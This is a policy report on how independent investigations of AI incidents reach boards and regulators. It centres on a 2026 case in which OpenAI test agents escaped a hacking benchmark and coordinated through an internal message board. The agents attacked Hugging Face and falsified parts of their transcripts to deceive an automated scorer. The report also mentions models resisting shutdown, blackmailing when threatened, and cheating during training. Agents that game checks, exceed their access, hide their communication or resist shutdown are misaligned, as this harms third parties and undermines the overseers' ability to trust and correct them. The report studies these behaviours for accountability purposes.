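# Reporting Independent AI Incident Investigations to Boards and Regulators

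## What is an independent investigation of an AI incident, and who can receive its conclusions?

An independent investigation of an AI incident is one in which people whom the developer (the company that trained the model) neither employs nor directs work out what an AI system did wrong and why. Such investigations are recent and few. The best known followed an incident in July 2026, when AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own, using tools such as a browser or a command line) escaped from a test at OpenAI and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models and data. OpenAI then let three outside researchers into its offices to study how the agents had behaved. Their report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), appeared on 26 August.

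Two of the three researchers worked for METR, a nonprofit that measures whether advanced AI systems could carry out dangerous tasks on their own, such as cyberattacks or resisting shutdown. It began as ARC Evals, a project of the Alignment Research Center, and became a separate organisation in December 2023. In August 2026 METR reported new funding commitments of about $71 million over six months. It has run pilot projects with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. It therefore already knows most of the companies it might later investigate. The third researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, came from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit.

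An AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes harm, or acts against its developer's or user's intent in a way that could have caused harm. The OECD, an intergovernmental body that publishes widely used AI definitions, defines the term more narrowly. Its definition, quoted in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025), requires actual harm, such as injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of rights or damage to property. The OECD calls an event that could plausibly lead to such harm a "hazard". The broader definition suits investigators better. If an agent deletes the code monitoring it and is caught, it may have hurt nobody, but its developer still needs to know why it did so.

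The act alone seldom answers that. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post on the Alignment Forum, works through the same example. If the model deleted the code out of confusion, say while trying to make a program run faster, a simple filter that holds destructive commands for user approval should be enough. If the model knew it was defying its developer, it will find a way round the filter, and the developer needs a stronger, more expensive safeguard. The post lists ten cases in which alarming behaviour turned out to have a more innocent explanation. In one, models working on maths problems disabled a shutdown mechanism, even when told not to, but stopped doing so once researchers made clear that the shutdown instruction took priority. At least three of the ten explanations come from Anthropic's examinations of its own models. They may well be right, but a developer has an obvious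 interest in finding an innocent explanation, which is one reason to have someone else investigate.

An incident can also have several causes. Ezell and colleagues sort them into system factors (training data, training methods, standing instructions, the code around the model), contextual factors (the task, the tools, the information the agent encounters) and cognitive errors, where the agent misreads something or decides badly. Suppose an agent sends a user's private data to a stranger because a web page contained hidden instructions. The developer filtered inputs too weakly, the page was malicious, and the agent treated a stranger's text as an order. Different people have to fix each of these problems, and some of those people do not work for the developer.

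### How an investigation differs from an evaluation, an audit, a review and a notice

A pre-release evaluation tests what a finished model can and will do before the public gets access to it. METR published a summary of one such evaluation, of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, on 26 June 2026. About two weeks later, copies of Sol joined the attack on Hugging Face, but they made up only about 5% of the agents involved. Nearly all the rest ran on an internal research model that OpenAI said it did not intend for production, so an evaluation of a model due for release would not have covered it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues more generally that tests on the final version could not have caught behaviour that arose much earlier in development. It proposes embedded evaluators, outside researchers who work inside a developer for weeks or months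 with access to internal systems and staff. Apollo has a stake in this because it is preparing to become an embedded evaluator, but the Hugging Face case supports the argument.

An audit checks whether a developer meets a claim or a standard, and it can take place when nothing has gone wrong. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers signed an accord at the White House in 2026 that commits them to independent external auditors. The rules for such work are still unsettled. The closest working example is METR's review, published on 20 October 2026, of the misalignment section of Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic made its case first, and METR then assessed it.

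In an internal review, the developer investigates itself, as OpenAI did in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. The report came out on the same day as METR's. It is 37 pages long and METR's is 91, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI engaged outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate key findings. That adds some assurance, but OpenAI chose the advisers and wrote the text. An internal review can still cover more than an outside one. OpenAI's covered the whole two months of the agents' activity, though in less depth than METR's, which concentrated on one week.

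The shortest form is the incident notice, which states that something happened. In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed six instances of "unexpected or concerning behavior", in which models covered up mistakes, made up data or moved files onto the open internet without permission. It then added that its agents had interacted in unanticipated ways with several US government websites, including two belonging to the Securities and Exchange Commission. Mother Jones' *Rest assured* (2026) records OpenAI's view that none of this amounted to a breach. A notice is quick and lets other people start looking for the same problem, but it doesn't give them enough information to test the developer's conclusion.

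### What investigators can share, and with whom

Raw evidence includes logs, transcripts, files, and interview notes. Conclusions are the investigators' judgments about what happened, why, and what should change. Recommendations for change can be shared separately from the other conclusions, which often makes sense because a developer may accept a finding but reject the proposed remedy.

Investigators can share their conclusions even when the evidence must stay confidential. OpenAI showed the METR and Redwood researchers about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning, known as the chain of thought, and a dump of 1.2 million entries from a message board the agents had set up. Without publishing either dataset, METR could tell the public that roughly 700 agents joined the attack and that their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test's automated scorer worked.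 METR's private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of raw reasoning, but OpenAI limited the public version to thirty, citing intellectual property, and METR paraphrased some of the others. Readers have to trust that the paraphrases are accurate, and exact wording matters a good deal when judging motive. The agreement with OpenAI also put the company's planned remedies out of scope, which left little room for recommendations.

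Ezell and colleagues propose a similar division. Some information belongs in the incident report, while the developer should keep other material, such as detailed logs, and give it to investigators on request. They point out that existing public databases of AI incidents depend on voluntary submissions and so usually lack the chain of thought, which is often what an investigator most needs.

Six groups might receive the conclusions.

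| Recipient | What it can do with a conclusion |
|---|---|
| Management | Repair the system, withdraw or retrain the model, change how staff run tests |
| Board (the directors who oversee managers) | Question the managers' account, hold back a launch, replace the chief executive |
| Regulator | Compare the events with the law, demand more evidence, order changes where it has the power |
| Affected companies | Close the hole, replace stolen credentials, warn their own customers |
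| Other developers | Search their own records for the same behaviour and fix the same weakness |
| Public, including researchers and legislators | Check the reasoning, decide whom to trust, press for new rules |

The board and the regulator are both oversight bodies because they stand outside management and have a duty to supervise the developer. So is a controlling foundation or trust, where a developer has one. Oversight bodies need very different information from the companies affected by an incident. The Decoder reports that the July intrusion compromised credentials on four platforms besides Hugging Face. Those four companies urgently needed a list of accounts and dates. That list would mean little to a director, who would instead want to know why OpenAI took at least a week to realise that its own models were responsible.

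### METR's framework of July 2026

METR published *How independent researchers could investigate AI propensities after misalignment incidents* on 28 July 2026, one day before it settled terms with OpenAI for the Hugging Face inquiry. A propensity is what a model tends to do, rather than what it can do. METR wants developers to log incidents systematically and investigate the most serious in depth, with independent researchers leading the work or at least reviewing it closely.

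Some of METR's questions are about the behaviour itself. METR asks which models took part, under what conditions, and with which safeguards switched on. It also asks how the agent's reasoning changed as events unfolded, whether it actively tried to deceive people, whether separate copies of the model colluded, and whether the agent would have done something worse in other circumstances. The remaining questions are about the root cause. They ask whether particular runs of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) taught the behaviour, whether it appeared suddenly, and whether the developer's planned fixes would reliably address its cause.

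The access investigators need depends on the questions they are trying to answer. With complete transcripts, or the software environments in which the agents worked, they can reconstruct who did what and follow the reasoning behind it. They can interview staff to learn what the transcripts don't contain. During its days at OpenAI, METR's team interviewed nine of the company's researchers in some depth, partly to learn how OpenAI had assembled the datasets it was handing over.

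Transcripts cannot show what an agent would have done in a different situation, so investigators must also run the models themselves, first in conditions close to the original and then with one thing changed. In an example from the Alignment Forum post, researchers studying why models threatened with deletion blackmail people removed one instruction from the prompt, which told the model to think about what its situation implied for its goals. Blackmail by Claude Opus 4.1 fell from 86% of runs to 18%.

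Finding the root cause also requires access to training. METR proposes that investigators run classifiers, which are AI models given a written instruction to flag a particular behaviour, over the training data to find out how often similar incidents occurred during training. For a more thorough inquiry, it suggests ablation tests, in which researchers remove part of the training data and study how the resulting model's behaviour changes. If the agents stop cheating once a set of exercises is removed, those exercises probably taught them to cheat.

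Two difficulties remain. First, an investigator can rerun an incident only if the developer saved the transcript and a snapshot of the files, and if the agent dealt with live outside websites, the situation may be impossible to recreate. Second, the same action fits many motives, and it is not clear that models have coherent, human-like motives at all. A conclusion about the order of events therefore deserves more confidence than one about why the agent acted, and a careful report will make this difference clear to its recipients.

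In its post, METR also acknowledges that a full inquiry could take weeks or months, but that a narrower first investigation could give the public and other parties the basic facts sooner. So METR, at least, had audiences beyond the developer in mind.

### Five tests of independence

Independence is a matter of degree, and it depends mostly on who appoints the investigators, who pays them, who sets the scope, who grants access, and who controls publication.

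OpenAI appointed METR and Redwood in the sense that it chose to invite them. Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* reports an argument by Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI. They observed that, as far as they knew, everyone who had examined the incident did so at OpenAI's discretion and with its consent. They contrasted this with the National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates air accidents. The board can issue subpoenas, and aircraft operators must preserve wreckage and records for it.

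The METR inquiry looks better on payment, because METR took no fee. It did accept free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000, which it used to analyse the evidence. Anthropic will directly pay its first embedded evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, and already runs a joint business group with it. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the companies they assess. Accenture seems to fail that test. Anthropic is also discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own money.

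OpenAI set the dates that the investigators could examine and agreed with them on seven questions, one of which it had requested. The investigation left out the root-cause half of METR's framework. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) lists other exclusions, including how well the safeguards worked and how good OpenAI's own investigation was. If a developer helps choose the questions, investigators can answer all of them honestly and still leave a partial picture. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* makes much the same complaint.

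The researchers had six days on the premises. They could request data but could not retrieve it from OpenAI's systems themselves, and they could not run the main model involved, which OpenAI said it had also closed to its own researchers. But OpenAI twice invited them back to address gaps they had pointed out in the data, and METR thought this made the report much stronger.

Who hears the conclusions depends most on who controls publication. OpenAI had a contractual right to redact any non-public information before others saw the report. METR had secured in advance the right to outline the scope and terms of the work, and it opened the report by stating that, except where noted, OpenAI had redacted nothing important to the conclusions. One commenter on the LessWrong version, *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior*, wrote that it "cannot be called an independent report in any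 sense", because OpenAI could refuse access next time if it disliked the result. That goes too far, since OpenAI could remove material but could not write the findings. But METR conceded part of the point, writing that it had been conscious of the risk of putting developers off future investigations and that this affected its judgement calls in drafting and redaction, although it stood by its substantive conclusions. Removing the redaction right would not remove that pressure, because any investigator who depends on developers for future access will feel it.

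Investigators can avoid the pressure by working without the developer. Transluce's *Incident Investigations* collects studies of agent activity on the public internet, which investigators can examine without a developer giving them access. One study, posted on 14 October 2026, describes what may be agents searching historical newspapers across five archives. The investigator could not identify the model or who was running it.

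## What did the Hugging Face investigation reveal, and what did it leave out?

In early July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack software. It used ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent gets a program with a known flaw and has to exploit that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each of which was supposed to work alone and without internet access. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended, and some of these agents looked for another way to pass. They found that they could use an internal OpenAI service to leave one another messages and to reach the internet.

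According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face announced a break-in on 16 July. OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July and disclosed this the next day, although one of its teams had seen an agent using a message board in late May. By then agents had also gained administrator control of a cluster of OpenAI's research computers. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data or its products.

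AI executives were asking for a fuller account within days, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). OpenAI promised a technical report and said that the OpenAI Foundation board's Safety and Security Committee was overseeing the review. On 29 July, OpenAI (2026) updated its first notice of the incident to add that METR and Redwood Research were assessing how the models had behaved. Their inquiry produced a private report for OpenAI and a shorter selection of evidence for everyone else, which makes it a real case for examining who learned what.

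### Three visits and a growing pile of evidence

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood conducted the investigation. They agreed with OpenAI to answer seven questions: which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, how they worked together, and whether ExploitGym itself had contributed to the behaviour. OpenAI had requested the last question.

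The investigators spent six days on site instead of the planned two, because they kept finding gaps in the evidence and OpenAI invited them back.

| Visit in 2026 | Transcripts available | State of the inquiry |
|---|---|---|
| 29 to 31 July | About 80, rising to about 285 | Too much doubt about the data to draw confident conclusions |
| 5 to 6 August | About 285 | Most of the agents' activity in the attack still missing |
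| 15 to 16 August | About 1,300 | Nearly complete record of the agents on the message board |

METR measured how much was missing from the transcripts by drawing 100 messages at random from the board and looking for the agent that had written each one. On the second visit, 15 of the 100 messages concerned the Hugging Face attack, and METR could match only three of them to an agent. OpenAI repeated the exercise with a larger sample and concluded that the transcripts held roughly 30% of the relevant activity. It then assembled a fuller set through a simple search for agents that had used the board. In a new sample of 100 messages, METR traced 93 to the exact action that produced them and six more to a likely author.

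METR asked for broader data on 3 August, but OpenAI preferred to continue with the data it had already supplied because collecting the rest would take substantial time. On 7 August, METR sent a draft that listed the missing activity as a limitation. On 12 August, OpenAI invited METR back to examine a more complete set. It is hard to know why OpenAI changed its mind, but a limitation that every reader would see must have made the missing data more awkward to leave out.

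The extra data changed the findings. The team discovered only on its third visit that agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts. Cotra told the New York Times, in an article republished by The Indian Express, that on its last day at OpenAI the team learned how the agents had organised themselves. If OpenAI had kept to the original two days, the public report would have been much thinner and probably less alarming.

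The transcripts were often millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word), so the team used its $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models to search them.

### What the agents did

About 1,200 agents used the main message board between 8 and 13 July and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. METR counted 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, and over 90% of them took part.

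Within hours of finding one another, the agents had worked out how to generate the correct flag for any task. But they had also read the ExploitGym research paper and inferred that a second check would go through their transcripts and fail any agent that had obtained its flag the wrong way. The agents on the board spent most of their effort trying to get round this check, and they raided Hugging Face mainly to look for clues about how the check worked. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so an agent could have submitted its flag and passed.

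Some of the cooperation was elaborate. One agent sent hundreds of assignments to others, which often passed parts of the work on. Recruiters looked for agents that had nearly used up their computing budget and pressed them to run experiments that would probably ruin those agents' chances of passing. The group learned something about the scorer from these experiments, but an agent working alone could not have run them and still used the results. METR therefore concluded that the group reached some milestones that no single agent could have.

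For future investigators, the most important finding is that agents falsified some transcripts. METR found at least 96, about 7% of the set, in which an agent had made parts of the record misleading, so that the transcript showed one command when a different one had run. In one trial, the agent appeared to issue a command that should have printed "REAL", but the transcript recorded the output as "SPOOFTEST". Every case METR found was a small test and easy to spot, and the agents' preparations remained visible in the transcripts. METR could not rule out subtler cases, since a better forgery would be harder to find. It found no sign that agents had managed to edit earlier entries, though many tried.

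Nearly all of this deception targeted the automated scorer. The team found little reasoning about how to fool people, and OpenAI's researchers told the team they had the same impression. The agents often wrote that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, and a few held back. One refused to take part, and another vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset because it considered this social engineering (tricking a person into granting access). These objections rarely had much effect. In the whole set, METR found between three and six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, but none of these agents did so.

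The number of messages is more secure than the conclusions about motive, because it comes from simple text searches and a count of files. The conclusions about motive depend on passages that copies of GPT-5.6 Sol picked out. Those copies made mistakes, some of which the team caught late.

### What the agreed scope left out

OpenAI said it started the period under investigation on 26 June because that was when a model first gained administrator access to the service that hosted the message boards, and ended it on 13 July because that was the date of the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face. Those dates suit an inquiry into one break-in but fit a wider inquiry into the agents' conduct rather poorly, because agents had been leaving each other messages since May and went on to compromise OpenAI's own systems, reaching the research cluster on 19 July.

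Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, told the New York Times that the attack on OpenAI's infrastructure was probably the more important one for judging how severe the incident was and whether OpenAI was fixing it. He has a point. Breaking into another company's servers does obvious harm, but an agent that controls its developer's machines may be able to interfere with the systems meant to contain it.

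The agreement also excluded three subjects that METR had wanted such investigations to cover: whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how the behaviour and the motives behind it arose in training. The team could study what the motives were, but it could not assess OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the security damage, OpenAI's investigation or its planned remedies.

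OpenAI covered much of this ground in its own technical report.

| Subject | METR and Redwood | OpenAI's technical report |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' conduct, 7 to 13 July | Detailed, with quoted reasoning and messages | Chronology of technical steps |
| Activity in May and June | Brief account, from 26 June only | Covered, including the first known message on 12 May |
| Origins in training | Excluded | Cheating and probing of systems rose during training |
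| Safeguards | Excluded | OpenAI's own tests of its customer-facing protections |
| Takeover of OpenAI's research cluster | Excluded | Outlined |
| Response and remedies | Excluded | Described by OpenAI itself |

OpenAI's admissions about training reflect poorly on the company, which is a reason to believe them. It found that agents had learned new ways to cheat during training and had been rewarded for it. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. The agent broke into where the original was stored, copied it and scored well, so training reinforced the cheating. OpenAI also found that the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication between agents, such as passing each other data, rose sharply during one of the training runs used to develop the main model.

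OpenAI's claims about safeguards call for more caution. It reported that running a model with ChatGPT's standing instructions and software could cut its tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold, and that OpenAI's current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI designed the ChatGPT test after the incident, and said it had also used hindsight to make its reviews better at finding this kind of behaviour. A monitor improved by studying one incident will tend to do well on that incident, but the next one may look different.

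CrowdStrike, another outside firm that helped OpenAI, checked the company's understanding of what the models had done inside OpenAI's and Hugging Face's networks, and of the effects on third parties. This was valuable work for security experts, but as OpenAI described it, it did not cover why training had produced agents that behaved this way.

### Private report, public report and OpenAI's report

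OpenAI limited METR's public report to thirty raw passages, while the private one had more than 100. METR chose the thirty it considered most important. It put paraphrases in curly brackets and used angle brackets around any part whose meaning it was unsure of. In at least one place it left out a paraphrase because it was not confident enough in its reading, and only readers inside OpenAI could check the original words there.

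The limit seems a little odd because OpenAI itself quoted more than a dozen raw passages of its own choosing in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary post from the same day. The limit may have a sensible explanation, since a large collection of reasoning might help a competitor imitate a model in a way that a few lines would not. But METR did not have the freedom OpenAI had to select passages for its own account without asking the other.

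When OpenAI used its right to redact, it and METR tried to agree on wording that would tell readers something was missing. For example, one bracketed note marks where OpenAI removed some context about how it had trained and used the main model. Redactions for which they could not agree on wording are covered by the redaction summary statement on the first page, where METR assures readers that OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions.

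The wording of METR's statement is useful because, if OpenAI had cut a damaging fact and refused to let METR mention the cut, METR could presumably have worded it differently, and readers would have known to be suspicious. This safeguard is limited, though, because METR judged importance against its own conclusions, which concerned seven questions. A detail about training could matter greatly to a regulator without affecting the answer to any of them.

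OpenAI influenced the text through comments as well as redaction. It commented on several drafts, and METR made corrections and changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone in response. Most authors would do the same with comments from someone who knew the facts, but the public cannot compare the drafts, and METR has acknowledged that it was thinking about whether developers would invite investigators again.

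OpenAI's technical report has different gaps. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, noted that the report omitted the specific prompt OpenAI's researchers gave the agents, any code, and the real messages that OpenAI staff had shown at a security conference three weeks earlier. Hugging Face had published a shorter, more technical account in July, with lines of code and evidence from its systems.

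The METR and OpenAI accounts also give different impressions of why the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI wrote in its technical report that the agents were looking to cheat by finding solutions online, and it gave the attack as an example of trying to steal them. METR found that the agents were mostly trying to learn how to deceive the scorer. In its summary post, OpenAI came much closer to METR's account, explaining that many agents kept attacking Hugging Face days after finding the right flag. The difference matters in practice because a developer can lock answers away if agents break in to steal them, but if agents break in to learn how to fool a check, the developer has to work out which of its other checks a model might try to fool.

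OpenAI's and METR's accounts of the falsified transcripts show a similar mismatch. OpenAI wrote that none of the tampering it had observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see, but METR reported false outputs in the transcripts that OpenAI had given it. The two statements may be compatible, because OpenAI may have meant that no agent altered a log after the fact, which agrees with METR's finding, or that its monitors read a separate record. But a director who read only OpenAI's report would think the evidence was sound, and would not see the reason METR's report gives to ask how far to trust it.

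METR had no chance to raise the point before publication because it did not see OpenAI's report until the report came out. OpenAI had seen METR's drafts and drew on the investigation for its own report. Checking the claims in OpenAI's report was also outside the scope of METR's investigation.

OpenAI wrote that the investigation and the remedies had gone through its safety governance, with independent oversight from the board's Safety and Security Committee. When describing the committee's role, OpenAI did not mention METR's private report or any meeting with the people who wrote it.

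### How independent the inquiry was

The weakest point is how the investigators were chosen. In *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, published in the newsletter Transformer, Jackson and Ford (2026) credited OpenAI for inviting outsiders and described the three researchers as among the most respected in their field. But they objected that a company with so much at stake had decided who would investigate and what they would see, and would also decide what to do about the findings. OpenAI happened to choose well, but nothing requires the next developer to do so.

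The inquiry does better on payment, because METR took no fee. But its free access to models gave the team a reason to examine the evidence with GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. The speed of the work also depended on OpenAI, which raised the team's processing limit tenfold between the first visit and the third. The model's filters for dangerous cyber content hindered the work until OpenAI gave the team a version without them. OpenAI helped in both cases, but an unwilling developer could have severely slowed the inquiry without refusing any request.

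The inquiry falls furthest short of a full investigation in its scope. OpenAI's dates and the seven agreed questions kept it from examining the company's own conduct, where an outside view would have been most useful to anyone supervising OpenAI.

OpenAI gave the researchers access to a large volume of transcripts, but they could read them only in the company's offices and had to take its word on some matters. OpenAI attested that the transcripts were unredacted and that the team was not missing anything critical to the incident from between 26 June and 6 July. METR tested whether the later transcripts were complete, but it saw only one transcript from before 6 July and had no equivalent check for that period.

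OpenAI and METR shared control of publication: OpenAI had the right to make redactions, while METR wrote the findings, chose the quotations and kept the right to describe the terms of the inquiry. That last right was important because most of the criticism of the inquiry draws on limits that METR itself disclosed.

The report is therefore good evidence about what the agents did in one week, but it provides no assurance about the rest of the incident, and METR was careful not to claim any.

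### The dispute over the limits, and what has followed

On 10 August Greg Casar, a Democratic member of Congress from Texas, led dozens of colleagues in demanding more information from OpenAI and from Anthropic, which had also disclosed security lapses. In their letter to OpenAI, which Casar's office published, they complained that the company had not released the relevant logs and called for congressional hearings and a full investigation, including into possible negligence.

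In reply, OpenAI referred them to its conference talk, its summary post, its technical report and the METR and Redwood assessment, according to a follow-up letter from the Office of Rep. Greg Casar. An inquiry whose scope OpenAI had helped to set thus became part of its answer to Congress. In a release on 2 September, the Office of Rep. Greg Casar (2026) quoted him as "deeply concerned about the limited scope" of the investigation, and he called the response insufficient because the logs were still missing. The logs contain working methods for breaking into real systems, so releasing them all would probably be a mistake. That is a reason to show them to Congress or a regulator in confidence, but OpenAI offered published material instead.

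An OpenAI spokesperson defended the arrangement to the New York Times, saying that it set an important precedent and that the company would use what it had learned to better support future investigations. METR also called it an excellent precedent and thanked OpenAI for sharing data so freely during a busy period. Neither response fully addresses the criticism, which is more about the subjects OpenAI excluded than about how much it helped with the rest. Cotra came closer to conceding the criticism. Jackson and Ford quote her view that the public should not have to rely on companies to bring in investigators or share data voluntarily.

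Heidy Khlaaf rejected the usual reason for such limits, which is to protect intellectual property. Khlaaf, a former OpenAI employee, is now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a policy research nonprofit. She pointed out that investigators get access to nuclear and aircraft systems, whose makers also care about their intellectual property.

Josh Hawley, a Republican senator who leads a subcommittee on disaster management, has since opened an investigation that takes up some of the excluded questions. He gave OpenAI until 1 October to answer 16 questions and hand over records, according to The Next Web's *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*. He asked for internal communications and for the reasoning behind its leaders' decisions, including the decision to keep testing after the company had detected problematic behaviour, which he called reckless.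 Hawley complained that the outside investigators had "limited visibility" into what led to the attack and what came after it, CyberScoop reported. OpenAI replied that it had investigated extensively and published a detailed report.

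## Why should a company's board hear the conclusions directly?

Directors meet a few times a year and learn most of what they know about a company's daily work from its managers. This usually works well enough, but it works badly after a serious incident, when the managers writing the briefing may be the people who approved the test, switched off the safeguards or decided that an early alarm could wait. Even without lying, they can describe their own decisions favorably or hold back a doubtful finding until the next meeting, and the directors will probably never notice.

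Managers may also be in a hurry. On 26 August 2026, the day METR's report came out, OpenAI wrote that its largest planned reinforcement learning run was on hold and that its new precautions had caused costly delays to its research. By 28 August OpenAI had restarted its largest frontier training run, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of the restructuring that loosened the nonprofit's control of OpenAI. The restart may have been safe, but METR had just reported that agents could falsify parts of their own transcripts, and anyone judging whether it was safe to resume training would have wanted to consider that carefully.

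Inside a company, only the board can overrule managers who get such a decision wrong. An employee can object and an outside researcher can publish, but neither can hold back a launch or replace the chief executive. Directors need to know when to use their power, but they depend for that information on the managers they might have to use it against. If investigators report to the board directly, directors can read the findings before anyone has summarised them and question the investigators without managers in the room. Financial auditors must already report some matters to the board.

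The argument applies only to serious incidents. California's attorney general alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). Directors could not usefully study an investigation of each one. Brown (2026), a security adviser at Microsoft who sits on several corporate boards, recommends in *The Board's Role in an AI Incident* that boards write down in advance how serious an AI incident must be before it reaches them, and decide which committee will handle it. His advice amounts to a reporting trigger, a preset condition that obliges someone to pass a report on. Without one, managers still decide case by case what the board needs to know.

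### How the May warning got lost

OpenAI's staff had at least three chances to catch the agents before the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI's technical report describes the sequence of events, which began in Artifactory, the internal service that agents used to download software packages. The agents turned it into a message board.

| Date in 2026 | What staff found | What followed |
|---|---|---|
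| Late May | One team saw an agent using the message board and saw agents reaching the internet without permission | Training and testing continued |
| 27 June | A security tool flagged agents probing the network, and responders traced this to ExploitGym agents using the message board | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of Artifactory | Staff took it offline, revoked credentials and blocked the known weaknesses |
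| 7 July | No new finding | Cybersecurity tests resumed, and agents were back on the internet the next day |

According to OpenAI, the leaders handling the July incident did not know the message board existed or understand how much the agents' communication mattered. The June failure is harder to excuse than the better-known one, the late-May sighting, because by June OpenAI's own responders had identified the message board. Eight days later, the people in charge of incident response still had not understood what it was.

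The leaders had evidence of a break-in, so they repaired the server and restarted the tests. If they had known that agents with unrelated tasks were sharing credentials and advice, they would have had good reason to suspect that the agents would look for another way to communicate. The agents found one on 8 July, by writing messages in folder names.

The episode is strong evidence that important facts inside a developer can fail to reach the people who need them, even when nobody is hiding them. A board that relies on a single chain of managers will miss whatever those managers miss. The episode is not evidence that managers kept the warning from the board, because OpenAI hasn't said what its directors heard in May, June or early July, and leaders who had not understood the problem could hardly have explained it to anyone else.

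An outside report would not have caught the problem in time either, because METR and Redwood did not arrive until 29 July. Directors also could not have learned from METR's report why the warnings had failed, because OpenAI's own response was outside the agreed scope. OpenAI has accepted that it should have reacted earlier and says it is still reviewing how it handled the early signs. Its directors depend on the company's own account of that response, so a wider scope would have helped them more than receiving METR's report sooner.

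### What directors owe under Delaware law

Directors also have a legal reason to want such reports. OpenAI and Anthropic are both Delaware corporations, and Delaware's courts have spent thirty years defining how much effort directors must make to stay informed.

The standard comes from a 1996 case about Caremark, a healthcare company that had paid about $250 million to settle claims over illegal payments to doctors. Chancellor William Allen wrote that directors must make a good-faith effort to set up a system that brings them the information they need. The state's Supreme Court adopted the rule ten years later in *Stone v. Ritter*. Shareholders suing on the company's behalf can now win by proving either that directors made no real attempt to set up a reporting system, or that they had one and consciously ignored what came through it. Even severe carelessness isn't enough, because in both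 cases shareholders have to prove bad faith, which means that the directors knew they were failing in their duty.

Few such claims got past the first stage until *Marchand v. Barnhill* in 2019. Blue Bell Creameries had sold ice cream contaminated with listeria, and three people died. Managers had been receiving worrying test results for years. The shareholders alleged that the board had no committee for food safety, no regular time to discuss it and no rule requiring managers to raise it. Blue Bell replied that it followed food regulations and that managers regularly briefed the board on operations. The Delaware Supreme Court let the suit proceed. It reasoned that food safety was "mission critical" to a company that made only ice cream, and that directors needed their own system for overseeing it.

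Two years later, Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn applied the same reasoning to Boeing, after two crashes of its 737 MAX had killed 346 people. According to the complaint, no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety, and employees' safety complaints reached managers but not directors. After the first crash, the directors accepted managers' assurances that the aircraft was safe and put off any investigation of their own. The second crash came less than five months after the first. Zurn allowed both kinds of claim to proceed, one that the directors had no system for monitoring safety and the other that they ignored a warning.

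A court would be unlikely to treat the control of AI agents as a side issue for a company whose whole business is building them. A direct report would also prevent directors from plausibly claiming later that they did not know how serious things were, as they could if they had received only a reassuring summary. If the board received the investigators' conclusions and did nothing, shareholders would have the beginnings of a claim. They might also be able to obtain the evidence, because Delaware lets shareholders with a proper purpose inspect board minutes and some of the papers behind board decisions.

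That could tempt directors to avoid hearing bad news. *Marchand* makes avoiding it riskier, because a board with no way of hearing about the company's most important danger is also exposed to liability. The safest course for directors is to receive the report, discuss it and record what they decided. Judges rarely second-guess an honest, informed decision, even if it turns out badly.

Directors are still rarely held liable. The Blue Bell and Boeing rulings decided only that the allegations, if true, were enough for the lawsuits to proceed. Both cases then settled, for $60 million and $237.5 million, without a finding that any director had acted in bad faith. In 2022 the Court of Chancery dismissed a claim against the directors of SolarWinds, a software company that Russian hackers had used to reach its customers. The shareholders alleged that the full board had not discussed cybersecurity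 at all for about two years. The judge thought this was far from ideal but not bad faith, and he noted that the company had not broken any law requiring particular security measures.

The distinction between breaking the law and running a business badly could decide a case about AI agents. SolarWinds was the victim of a crime, whereas OpenAI's agents carried out the intrusion. California argues that OpenAI's testing broke state law. If the state wins, a claim against the directors would look more like Boeing's case than SolarWinds'. The state has also named the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that oversees the company, as a defendant, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

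A claim of this kind also needs a shareholder willing to bring it. OpenAI is still privately held, mostly by its foundation, large investors and staff. Anthropic has had public shareholders since it listed in November 2026, so its directors probably face a greater risk of being sued.

### The bodies that could receive a report

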